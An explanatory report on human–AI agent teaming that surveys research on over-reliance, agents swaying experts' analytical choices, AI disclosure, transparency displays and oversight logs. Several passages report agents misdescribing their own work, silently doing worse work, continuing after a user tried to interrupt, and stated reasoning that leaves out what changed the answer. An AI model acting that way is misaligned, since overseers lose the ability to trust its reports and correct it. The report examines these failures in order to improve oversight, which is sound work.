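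Several natural ways of checking failed. One participant had agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent whether it had met the requirements, but neither found the leak. Two others tried to read the output closely, and both scored 38% for validity. In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis. About 70% noticed that it wrongly left out people who did not use the product, an error visible in the text, but nobody noticed that the discussion explained what a negative correlation would mean when the figures showed a correlation of almost zero. Readers can catch that error only by comparing the text with the figures, so a review of the bus report should explicitly include this step.

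The study is small, and trust and expertise went together, with only one expert having low trust. Ma and colleagues present the results as hypotheses. The count of missed leaks is more worrying, though, and does not depend on any correlation.

Both formulas cover only accepting or rejecting an answer, but sometimes the best response is to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately chose the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that almost all of its advice was wrong.

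| Experiment (no money at stake) | Declined to answer without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prewritten wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| 3: no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4: AI answer appears automatically | 35% | 1% |

In the second experiment, people without AI answered correctly 28% of the time, with an average confidence of about 30 out of 100. People with AI answered correctly 10% of the time, with a confidence of 76.

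Financial incentives helped a little. In the last three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. With money at stake, people who chose when to consult the AI asked it less often, and correct answers among participants with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. Still, at most 8% of their responses were "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the incentives on how often people declined, but found no sign of this.

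Because the advice was almost always wrong, the design could reveal over-reliance but not under-reliance. Stronger models answered most of the questions correctly, so accepting their answers would often have been sensible. A narrower finding applies to the bus project. Without the agent, Priya might have written "unknown" beside a blank arrival time. She may not consider that once she sees a fluent suggestion, so the form should offer "unknown" as a choice.

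### Questions with no single right answer

The office must also decide whether to report the average delay per bus or per passenger. A late bus with eighty people aboard counts once by the first measure and eighty times by the second, and a competent analyst could defend either. If Priya adopts the agent's preference, she may be deferring to it, but the formula for over-reliance can't show this because it divides by the number of wrong answers, which here is zero.

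In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found a way to measure whether people rely on an agent when they should. According to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic's summary of their trial from 27 October, they wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, an agent for programming and data work, running on Claude Opus 4.8. A fictional farming cooperative offered its members a subsidised advice service, and the participant, as lead analyst, had to estimate its effect and recommend expanding or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The work contained five open decisions, which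 Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options:

| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Farms to cover | All members | Only farms in the programme |
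| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

For each decision by each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

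On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. The benchmark is 50% because a coin flip decided which side the agent took. This holds even if participants had strong views of their own. If they had all always picked yield per hectare, for example, the agent would still have been on their side about half of the time.

The researchers also express this result as an effect of 72 percentage points. About 86% of participants chose the first option when the agent leaned towards it, and about 14% did when the agent leaned the other way. In general, the difference between these two percentages is twice the agreement rate minus 100. The same result would occur if people followed the agent on 72 of 100 decisions and chose without regard to it on the other 28. They would agree with it by chance on half of those 28, for a total of 72 + 14 = 86 agreements.

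The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean shifted that choice by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The 23-point effect on whether participants recommended a policy that contradicted their own estimate was also not significant (p = 0.110). With 50 participants, these results are compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

The agent's influence through the earlier decisions may matter more. In a further analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, the four assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This is plausible because the choice of measure and method can move the estimate above or below the board's threshold, which determines the recommendation. Even if Priya overruled the agent on the headline, her headline could still depend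 on the agent's earlier choice between buses and passengers.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, KIberblick reports. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, so people rarely changed sides unprompted. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. This is one more reason not to use a trust score to decide whose work needs review.

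Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the rest.

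The 15% does not prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, because analysts who justify a method normally give reasons for it and leave out who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Either way, someone reading the justifications could not have told that a coin flip had decided most of the analysis.

Even before there were language-model agents, people sometimes denied being influenced by information they had been shown. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which estate agents with years of experience valued houses whose listed prices the researchers had manipulated. The listed prices influenced the estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

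The 86% may not apply elsewhere. The agent was told to take a side, the study used one task with synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, but this matters little for an effect of 72 points. However, ordinary agents also have leanings. When it was not told to favour a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

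The trial also included analyses done without the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of these had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65. These figures do not show that the agent caused the improvement. The coin flips assigned leans, not access to the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. The agent probably did prevent some coding errors, since it writes good code, but measuring how many would have required randomly assigning access to it. The 86% figure does not have this problem, because everyone in that comparison had the same agent and only the coin flip differed.

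### Whether following the agent is a fault

Arguably, the participants did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and the analysts were new to farming. It is normal to take a sensible suggestion from a well-informed colleague, and deliberating more over each choice would have taken longer without making the result more correct.

People who reject an agent's arbitrary choices may replace them with choices that reflect their own biases. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many teams of researchers analysed the same question about immigration. Teams opposed to immigration tended to choose different measures and sets of countries from teams in favour of it, and their estimates shifted accordingly. When two coding agents were given an anti-immigration view in their instructions, their estimates hardly moved. Following the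 agent might therefore remove an analyst's personal bias from the result.

The other answer is that the council takes Jonas's signature on the report as a sign that somebody weighed the choices. If the agent's default settled them, the signature no longer shows that, and a reviewer who looks for errors will find none, because neither option is an error. The damage grows when many teams use the same model. If ten offices choose to measure delay per bus, that gives the council some evidence that the measure is sensible when they chose independently, but it counts as only one opinion when they all accepted the same default. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety, where the agent's maker would be helping to decide how people judge its own kind of product.

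The second answer is stronger wherever someone is paying for an independent view, as with an audit, a second opinion or a recommendation to a council. Elsewhere the first is good enough, as with the order of the columns, where nobody needs Priya's independent judgment. Even in the bus report, accepting the measure per bus is fine if the person presenting the result knows that there was a choice and whether the headline would hold under the other measure. Similarly, before Turner signs an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

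### Improving reliance

On 77% of the analytical decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick therefore suggests that people note their own inclination before writing the prompt.

The trial did not test this, and its results are only modestly encouraging. Participants who had already taken the opposite side still gave it up 60% of the time. That is less than the general rate of agreement, but people who take a side early probably differ from those who don't. The stronger argument for the note is that if Priya writes one line before each consultation, the office can count after thirty decisions how often she moved towards the agent, and can ask her what changed her mind. She should be free to write "no view yet", since having to state a view would push her into the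 guessing that Marcoccia and colleagues observed.

**Having the agent argue both sides.** According to the paper on the trial, the agent gained its influence by "making the case for only one option". It seldom explained why a competent professional might choose the other. The paper proposes that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. Turner thinks an analyst could get much of this today by asking for it in the agent's standing instructions.

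Direct evidence that it helps to have an agent argue both sides is also missing. The closest is BIT's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), an online experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. In a scenario about choosing a meeting room, one version of AI help reduced sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. But BIT also found that, depending on the design and the bias, AI may give people a plausible but unsound reason for a bad choice. An agent that argues both sides can also make one case more attractive than the other. Repeating the Anthropic trial with such an agent would test the remedy directly. If it works, the 72 points should shrink.

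**Checking by stakes.** Nobody can check everything, but a check is worth doing when it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose the agent gets 5% of one kind of item wrong and Priya's check catches half of the errors. If an uncaught error would take up two working days of the office's time, or 960 minutes, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 960 = 24 minutes on average, so it is worth doing if it takes 20 minutes. If the error would take up only ten minutes, the check saves 15 seconds on average. This calculation leaves out any right answers that Priya changes to wrong ones, which would make checking less worthwhile.

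In the "I don't know" experiments, people with money at stake consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still did far worse than people without it, so telling staff that a task is important will not be enough. Records of real use are a little more encouraging. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often when something looks unusual, and most of what the agent does is low-risk and reversible. The logs do not show how many errors these users missed. For more important work, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives examples of specific checks: which methods the agent used, which files it opened, and whether somebody can reproduce the result.

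A judgment call has no error to find, so the check is instead whether the conclusion changes when the choice does. The farming analysis had four decisions with two options each, which makes 16 versions. An analyst working by hand would be unlikely to run them all, but an agent can do so quickly. If 15 versions support expanding the programme, the agent's leanings made little difference. If only eight do, the board should be told about the split before it receives a recommendation.

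**Repairing trust after an error.** After the cancelled buses, Jonas may rely too little on the agent, even for the charts it draws well. There is little research on how to prevent this in mixed teams. *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) notes that many quantitative studies examine trust, but that there is a significant gap in knowledge about how people experience losing and rebuilding it.

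The measures above at least define what a successful repair would be. Restoring Jonas's trust score to Monday's level would be a mistake, because he trusted the agent too much then. The office wants his over-reliance on the cleaning to fall while his under-reliance on the charts stays low, and it has to measure the two separately. He would learn more from a note explaining which rows were lost, which rule caused it and what has changed, followed by a test on old files with planted gaps, than from a fluent apology, which gives him no information about the agent's cleaning or its charts. If the agent finds 19 of the 20 gaps in the test, he has a reason to relax his checks on missing data, but he should keep them if it finds only 12. Practice of this kind can also be part of training.

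## Choosing what the agent shows its teammates

Jonas can learn from a test on old files how far to rely on the agent in general, but on an ordinary night he and Priya have only what the agent shows them. It can show them, roughly in the order they need it, the fact that it is an AI, its goal and plan, what it has done, its reasons, how sure it is, and what it expects to happen next. Showing everything all the time would be a mistake, because reading takes time and some of the information may be wrong.

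### Telling people that a teammate is an AI

Priya and Jonas know that the agent is software, but a depot manager who gets a friendly message from it about a broken sensor may not. People are bad at guessing whether a teammate is an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into 572 groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Some groups were all human, while others had one or two AI members. Everyone, including the AI members, appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The AI members wrote casually, made occasional small errors and were instructed never to reveal what they were. Participants did not know that AI might take part.

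Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They labelled 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones, so these labels barely distinguished the two. In Ju and Aral's advertising experiment, by contrast, nearly everyone with an agent realised it was AI. Ju and Aral's sessions were four times as long, and Yan and colleagues had tuned the timing of their agents' messages to seem human. Whether people notice an agent probably depends a good deal on whether its designer wants them to.

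Each AI member had either a supportive persona, which encouraged people and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned and objected. Raters scored discussions among two people and a supportive AI 0.59 standard deviations higher than discussions in all-human groups, and discussions with a contrarian AI 0.86 standard deviations lower. The contrarian AI also reduced psychological safety (people's sense that they can speak up or admit a mistake without penalty) by 0.67 standard deviations. But on a task with a known best answer, ranking equipment for surviving a crash in winter, people improved more after talking with one contrarian AI than after talking only with other people. A team that tuned its agent for pleasant discussions could lose that benefit.

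These effects remained after Yan and colleagues adjusted for how well each participant distinguished AI from human teammates. But guessing correctly that Kevin is an AI is different from knowing it before he starts to object, and the experiment had no condition in which participants were told, so we can't tell whether disclosure would have softened the contrarian's effect.

The main argument against telling people that AI was involved is that it can make them think less of good work. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who suspected that AI had written a message were less satisfied, even when the AI had improved the communication. Texas A&M (2026) describes research that supports disclosure. Customers reacted worst to hotel booking chatbots that seemed unreliable, deceptive or intrusive, and the researchers recommend clear disclosure as a simple way to improve trust.

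A team has a better reason than a hotel to disclose who is an agent. Suppose Jonas asks in a channel whether to measure delays per bus, and Kevin and Stuart both say yes. If they are two copies of one model, he has little more than one opinion, but he can't discount the second without knowing what they are. Any goodwill gained by secrecy is also likely to disappear when somebody finds out.

European Union law partly settles the question. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. It would hardly be obvious from a friendly message to a depot manager. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must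 also disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility for it. The bus report would normally fall under that exception even if the agent had drafted it, because Jonas reviews it and the office has editorial responsibility.

The Act does not generally require Jonas to tell Priya which paragraphs the agent wrote. The team needs its own rule, because she would check a figure Jonas copied from the records differently from one the agent calculated. A short label on each piece of work is enough, and it should stay attached when somebody forwards the work.

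### Goals, plans and the three levels of transparency

People also need to know what the agent is trying to do. The best-known scheme for organising this information is situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT), which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, and each level of SAT supports one of these. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) briefly describes the levels and includes the agent's capabilities and constraints in the second, along with its reasoning.

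Here is what the agent could have posted before it deleted anything from the bus data:

| Level | What it covers | Sample display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal, plan and current action | "Goal: average bus delay for last year. Now cleaning the records. Next step: delete the 1,200 journeys, out of 48,000, that have no arrival time." |
| 2 | Reasoning, capabilities and constraints | "I can't calculate a delay without an arrival time. I am assuming that the blanks are recording errors. The files do not explain them, and I have no access to the depots' staff." |
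| 3 | Expected results and uncertainty | "900 of the 1,200 journeys are from January. If the blanks are cancelled buses, deleting them will make the service look better than it was. If nobody replies, I will keep the rows." |

Priya could easily let the Level 1 message pass, since it describes a routine step. She can recognise the mistake in the Level 2 message because she knows what a blank arrival time means. Jonas doesn't know that, but he would learn from the Level 3 message that the step could change his headline.

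Not every message needs all three levels. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), which applies the scheme to present-day agents, recommends matching the level to the phase of the work. The agent should volunteer its reasons and predictions during planning, when uncertainty is high, and on unfamiliar tasks, where people have no expectations of their own to go by. A Level 1 message is enough for a task the agent has repeated many times, such as merging the depots' files.

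*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* points out that information in SAT flows only from the machine to the person. A framework for robots that Lyons published in 2013 is also one-way, but unlike SAT, it includes what the robot has understood about the people around it. An agent could write, for example, "I understand that the report is due on Friday and that Priya will check the cleaned file." Jonas, who has moved the deadline to Thursday, would then see that the agent has the wrong date.

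A plan is more useful if people can change it. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) suggests letting users edit a plan before the agent carries out the next steps. The results may resemble those of He and colleagues' experiment with editable plans, described earlier, in which people repaired some flawed plans but were no better at judging which plans to trust.

A user study by Ravi (2026), *Seeing inside AI Agents*, compares how well people understand an agent, whether they can verify its work and how they interact with it under different conditions of transparency. People can understand an agent's decision without being able to verify the result. For example, an airline passenger may understand that an agent rebooked her because her connection was too short, but have no way to check that the new seat exists. Ravi submitted the paper to the CHI conference and later to OzCHI 2026, where it was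 under review, so it is too early to choose a level of transparency based on this study.

### What the agent has done

To find out what the agent did overnight, Priya can read a log or the agent's own account, such as a summary of the night's work. The surrounding software adds to the log whenever the agent runs a command, opens a file or sends a message. The agent's account is shorter, easier to follow and often correct, so most people will read it first.

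The agent's summary comes from the same model that did the work. If the agent misread the column of arrival times, the summary will probably repeat the misreading, and asking the agent whether it is sure only produces another account from the same model. A row count logged by the system does not depend on what the agent understood. If the file had 48,000 rows before the cleaning and has 46,800 now, then 1,200 are gone, even if the summary mentions only "minor formatting changes". Priya can therefore check the summary against the log, but she can't rely on the summary to verify either one.

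OpenAI reported cases in 2026 in which its agents misdescribed what they had done or did worse work without saying so. Agents also fail in more ordinary ways, such as reporting that a task is finished when a click had no effect. How common these failures are depends on the model and the task, as a developer found in small tests of agents that operate a web browser. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, the developer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a failure that occurred with one model but not with another. The developer built two new tasks to reproduce it, saw no silent failures in ten runs, and so withdrew an earlier claim that browser agents have this fault in general. A team therefore can't look up an error rate for its agent's summaries and has to compare some of them with the logs.

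Logs have weaknesses too. They are independent evidence only if the agent cannot edit them, so they don't belong in a shared folder where the agent can overwrite files. They also record what the agent did, but not whether it was appropriate. For example, an entry can accurately show that the agent deleted 1,200 rows without showing that those rows recorded cancelled buses.

Some evidence mixes the two. When an agent writes a test for its own code and the test passes, the software recorded the pass, but the agent decided what to test. If it assumed that blanks were errors, it may have written a test to confirm that no blanks remain, and deleting the cancelled buses would pass that test. Priya needs at least one check that she or a colleague chose.

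No standard yet exists for what to record. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey, lists plans, tool use, changes to the agent's memory and signals between agents as possible records, and concludes that there is too little research on which of these to keep and how to verify them. For the bus project, the original files matter most, because without them nobody can reconstruct what the agent removed.

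### Why people miss what the log contains

Suppose the agent logs 400 lines overnight and Priya needs five seconds to read each one. Reading them all would take 33 minutes, and she has set aside only twenty to check the file. She will skim the log, or open it only when something looks wrong. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) found the second habit among 13 early adopters they interviewed at a large technology company, who both built and used multi-agent systems. These adopters turned to traces, the step-by-step records of a run, mainly after something unexpected had happened. That works for a crash or an absurd figure. But with the buses missing, the chart still looked clean and the average plausible, so nothing would have prompted Priya to open the log.

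*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways to make traces easier to check. In a first study, 12 people found the existing display wordy and slow to read, and missed small but important errors. The researchers then built three alternative designs. One of them, a flowchart, showed the overall process most clearly, but people found the fewest errors with it and liked it least. One reason may be that a diagram of sensible steps looks reassuring even if the agent carried some of them out incorrectly.

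A further study, again with 12 people, tested the researchers' improved interface. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Both figures are rough because the study was so small, but they show a trade-off. A tidier display saves time on the errors people find and may leave them less suspicious of the ones they miss. Tests of new displays should record people's confidence when they miss errors as well as the number they find, because this display would have seemed a clear success if only speed had been measured.

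*From Review to Reuse* (2026), which reviews earlier work before presenting its own interface, notes that more detail about an agent's steps can make its behaviour harder to understand. But it also notes that when people look only at the final result, errors accumulate and become harder to fix. Asking people to confirm every step interrupts the work that the agent was supposed to take over.

One way to reduce the reading is to put the evidence next to the action. *Terminal Is All You Need* observes that a text terminal shows the agent's proposals, explanations, actions and requests for approval in one stream. An agent that clicks through ordinary programs leaves no such stream, so the paper proposes a permanent on-screen list of its clicks and notes beside the items it is working on. For the bus data, the office could also choose a few figures in advance: rows before, rows after, and rows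 removed for each depot and month. The software would calculate these and place them above the agent's summary. Priya could read them in a minute, easily spot a loss of 900 journeys in January, and open the full log only to find out why.

### What explanations do to trust

People trust a machine more when it explains an unexpected step. The clearest demonstration predates the current generation of agents and used a robot in a simulated military mission. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people, mostly young adults, follow a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies. In training, the robot led them over a bridge, and they learned to keep strictly to this route because it had been coordinated with the pilot. During the mission itself, the robot turned off the route.

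The robot gave half of the participants spoken updates throughout, and at the turn it told them it had found a faster way because the river had dried up. For the other half, it turned silently. The outcome also varied. The team either crossed the dry riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or ran into quicksand and missed the helicopter.

Just after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than people with the silent robot. By the end the gap had shrunk to 0.8 points, while success or failure made a difference of 1.6 points. Explaining did not increase participants' reported workload.

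Kox and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations protect trust against surprises. The finding is useful for cases where the machine has a good reason and silence would make people take over needlessly. But in the failed missions the explanation was wrong, because the river had not dried up enough to cross. The experiment found no sign that explaining helped less in those missions, although with about 20 people in each condition it could have missed such a difference. People apparently trusted the robot more for explaining itself even when the explanation had just led them into quicksand. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the updates, because the silent robot gave neither. And it measured ratings of trust, without testing whether people would have stopped the robot at the right moment.

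Studies of AI advice raise the same concern. *Human-Agent Interaction & Trust*, an online survey of the field, summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues which found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI answers, whether or not the answers were correct. It also cites research by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which explanations affected whether people followed recommendations but did not help them tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Both predate current agents, but better prose is unlikely to have removed the problem, since a more fluent explanation also makes a wrong answer more convincing.

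Reasons can help when the reader has the expertise and the time to test them. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from controllers who watched two types of agent direct simulated traffic. The controllers would not trust an agent unless they could see how it was making its decisions. They also had to be able to make sense of those decisions while traffic was moving, and to judge the agent's actions professionally competent. Explanations therefore need to be short enough to read in the time available, and they cannot make up for a manoeuvre that a good controller would never choose.

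Priya is in a similar position with the arrival times. She can immediately reject "blanks are recording errors", but Jonas would probably find it reassuring. So the agent should give its reasons to the person who can dispute them, and show Jonas the expected effect on the headline instead.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A sensible explanation may not describe how the agent arrived at its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Transparency & Explainability*, a design guide, warns that users can perceive only plausibility. It cites *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) by Barez and colleagues. Chain of thought is the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. It is more text from the model and may leave out something that influenced the answer, even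 though it looks like a record of the model's thinking.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by changing the question. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. That model is now several generations old, and the figure for a current one could be higher or lower. The method still works, and a team can use it without access to the model's internals.

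Suppose the agent explains that it deleted the blank rows because it took them for recording errors. Whether that was the real cause hardly matters for correcting this file, because Priya can show that the blanks aren't recording errors. It matters more when Jonas uses the explanation to predict what the agent will do next month. If the explanation is faithful, the agent should keep rows that somebody has marked as cancelled. If the agent actually removes any row with a gap, it will delete those too. The office can test this by writing "cancelled" beside fifty of the blanks in a copy of the file and running the agent again. If all fifty rows disappear, Jonas should not rely on the explanation to predict what the agent will do.

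Such a test covers only one explanation of one kind of step. It also needs several runs, because an agent can handle the same file differently each time. That effort makes sense for a cleaning rule the office will use every month, but not for the colour of a chart.

A more experimental approach measures activity inside the model instead of relying on its text. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested a display of such measurements with 246 people talking to chatbots. Without the display, people estimated the chatbot's internal scores for various behaviours less accurately after a first conversation than before it. With the display, people's error was 0.36 standard deviations lower than in the comparison groups. The same measurements served as the correct answers, so the study is better evidence that people can learn from the display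 than that the display is accurate. The researchers suggest a future version for monitoring agents on long tasks. For now, a simple check such as a row count is more useful for investigating a problem in an office spreadsheet.

### Uncertainty and what comes next

"I am 90% sure" is another account by the agent. It can be informative, but Priya needs to know what the doubt is about and how she could resolve it. The message "150 of the 1,200 blanks have a note reading 'cancelled', and I found no explanation for the other 1,050" is more useful to her than "cleaning complete, 90% confidence." It has no confidence percentage, but she can see from it whom to call, and the software can verify the 150.

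The team's own records provide another measure of uncertainty. *Human-Agent Interaction & Trust* notes that people calibrate their trust faster when they can see how accurate an agent has been in each area of work. The display might include a line such as "found 12 of 20 planted gaps in the last test", with a separate line for charts. Someone would have to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

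An agent can also show uncertainty by stopping to ask. The same survey reports Anthropic's finding that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. The finding does not show that Claude Code asks about the right things, and an agent that misses a problem cannot ask about it. On Tuesday night the agent registered no uncertainty about the blanks. The office's rule that the agent asks before deleting should therefore apply however confident the agent appears.

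An agent's predictions about the work help people plan and catch misunderstandings early. If the agent writes "I will draw the charts at noon on Wednesday from the file as it stands then", Priya knows how long she has to object, and Jonas knows that the charts will change if she objects late.

### Matching the information to the decision

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. These require different information. An auditor can spend an hour reading the full log, while a person steering the agent needs to know what it is about to do.

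Real-time displays are of little use unless the person can also act on them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, includes cases in which an agent carries on after the user tries to interrupt it. The user interface can also confuse people when the software works as intended. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users who saw a "Take Over" request while an agent was making slides thought they should make the slides themselves. The agent only needed them to sign in and then return control. The request should have included the action needed, the reason the agent could not do it and what would happen afterwards.

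*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* points out that agents retrieve, transform and pass along information before it reaches a person, which makes it harder to trace its source and tell whether somebody has verified it. An average delay may have passed through a depot's export, the agent's cleaning and a chart by the time Jonas receives it. "Checked" beside the figure could mean that Priya compared it with the records or that the agent reread its own summary.

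The table therefore gives both the information that each decision needs and the place to get it.

| Decision | What the person needs to know | Where to get it | In the bus project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the work | What changed, what supports the result, and which checks are still missing | System records and a check that a person chose | Rows before and after for each depot and month, plus ten delays that Priya recalculates |
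| Correct it | The assumption behind the step, where else the agent used it, and how to undo it | The agent's stated reasons, tested against the data | "Blanks are recording errors", a list of the files affected, and the originals |
| Take over | What has finished, what is still running, what nobody can undo, and when the agent will resume | The log and the current state of the files | Cleaning stopped after four of nine depots; Priya settles the blanks and then restarts the agent |
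| Hand it on | Who or what produced each part, which version it is, who checked what, and which questions remain open | System records and a note from a named person | File version, the agent's label on the charts, Priya's note on the blanks, and the choice between delay per bus and per passenger |

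## Adding an agent to a group of several people

Suppose Amina, who manages a bus depot, joins Priya and Jonas, and the three of them share a chat channel with the agent. These four members form six pairs. Experiments with one person and one agent give us some information about the three pairs that include the agent, but none about the three pairs of people.

The agent can still affect how those people treat each other. Ju and Aral found that people write less about themselves to an agent than to a human partner. They point out that people don't need to build rapport with an AI partner or make up with it after a quarrel. Priya loses nothing by sending the agent bare instructions, but Amina reads the same channel and may mind if that becomes the usual tone there.

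The agent also has to serve people who want different things and have a right to know different things, a problem that an agent working for one person doesn't have. Jonas wants a chart by noon, but Priya wants the agent to wait until she has checked the blanks. Amina tells the agent privately that most of her January cancellations happened because drivers were off sick, and asks it to keep this quiet until she has spoken to the staff council. The agent now knows something that would correct Jonas's headline but doesn't have permission to tell him.

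### How people respond to each other

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, which Nia Nixon and colleagues published in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. About 80 undergraduates had 18 minutes to decide, by text chat, whether to send a rescue team up a mountain in a storm to reach a stranded climber. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and an agent called Clever Lamarr, which had instructions to behave like a peer.

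The researchers scored the chats with Group Communication Analysis, a method that compares the meaning of each message with the messages before it. If Priya writes "January looks odd" and Amina answers "January was the snow", the messages are close in meaning, which raises Amina's score for responsiveness and Priya's score for social impact, the tendency to get a response. An off-topic reply would raise neither score. Other measures cover how much each member writes, how closely they stick to their own earlier points, how much new information they add and how much information each message contains.

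SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) reports these averages:

| Measure | Students with an agent | Students in all-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging (feeling valued, accepted and connected) | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Students in groups with an agent were about a third less responsive, and their own messages got about a third less response. The difference in belonging was borderline statistically significant. Students with an agent also felt significantly less strongly that everyone had an equal voice.

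The agent wrote more than either student in all 16 groups, and its messages contained less new information than theirs. The students' messages contained about as much new information as those in the all-human groups, but teammates picked up their ideas less often.

Students felt less valued when the agent took up more of the conversation, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the true correlation could be from almost zero to about −0.8. The consultant Scott Graffius notes in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026) that the researchers never varied how much the agent talked. Perhaps students who already felt out of place wrote less, which increased the agent's share of the conversation. He also notes that the agent ran on a small model with very short replies, so a better or quieter agent might have done less harm.

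A bigger problem is that the groups with an agent had one fewer student, so each student had one other student to respond to instead of two. That alone could change the scores. A third set of groups, with two students and no agent, would have separated the effect of the agent from the effect of having one fewer student.

An earlier Irvine experiment had the same difference in group size. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), 179 students ranked 15 salvaged items by their importance for survival after a crash. Half of the 74 groups had three students, and half had two students and an agent built on GPT-4. Students with an agent scored 0.092 for responsiveness and students without one scored 0.080. This difference was in the opposite direction but was not significant.

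Having one fewer person did not lower the score in the earlier experiment, so group size alone is unlikely to explain the 2026 result. The earlier experiment is also evidence that adding an agent doesn't always make people less responsive. The tasks may explain the difference, since two people can sort a list of equipment while an agent keeps track, but a moral decision depends more on hearing each other out. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different models and instructions.

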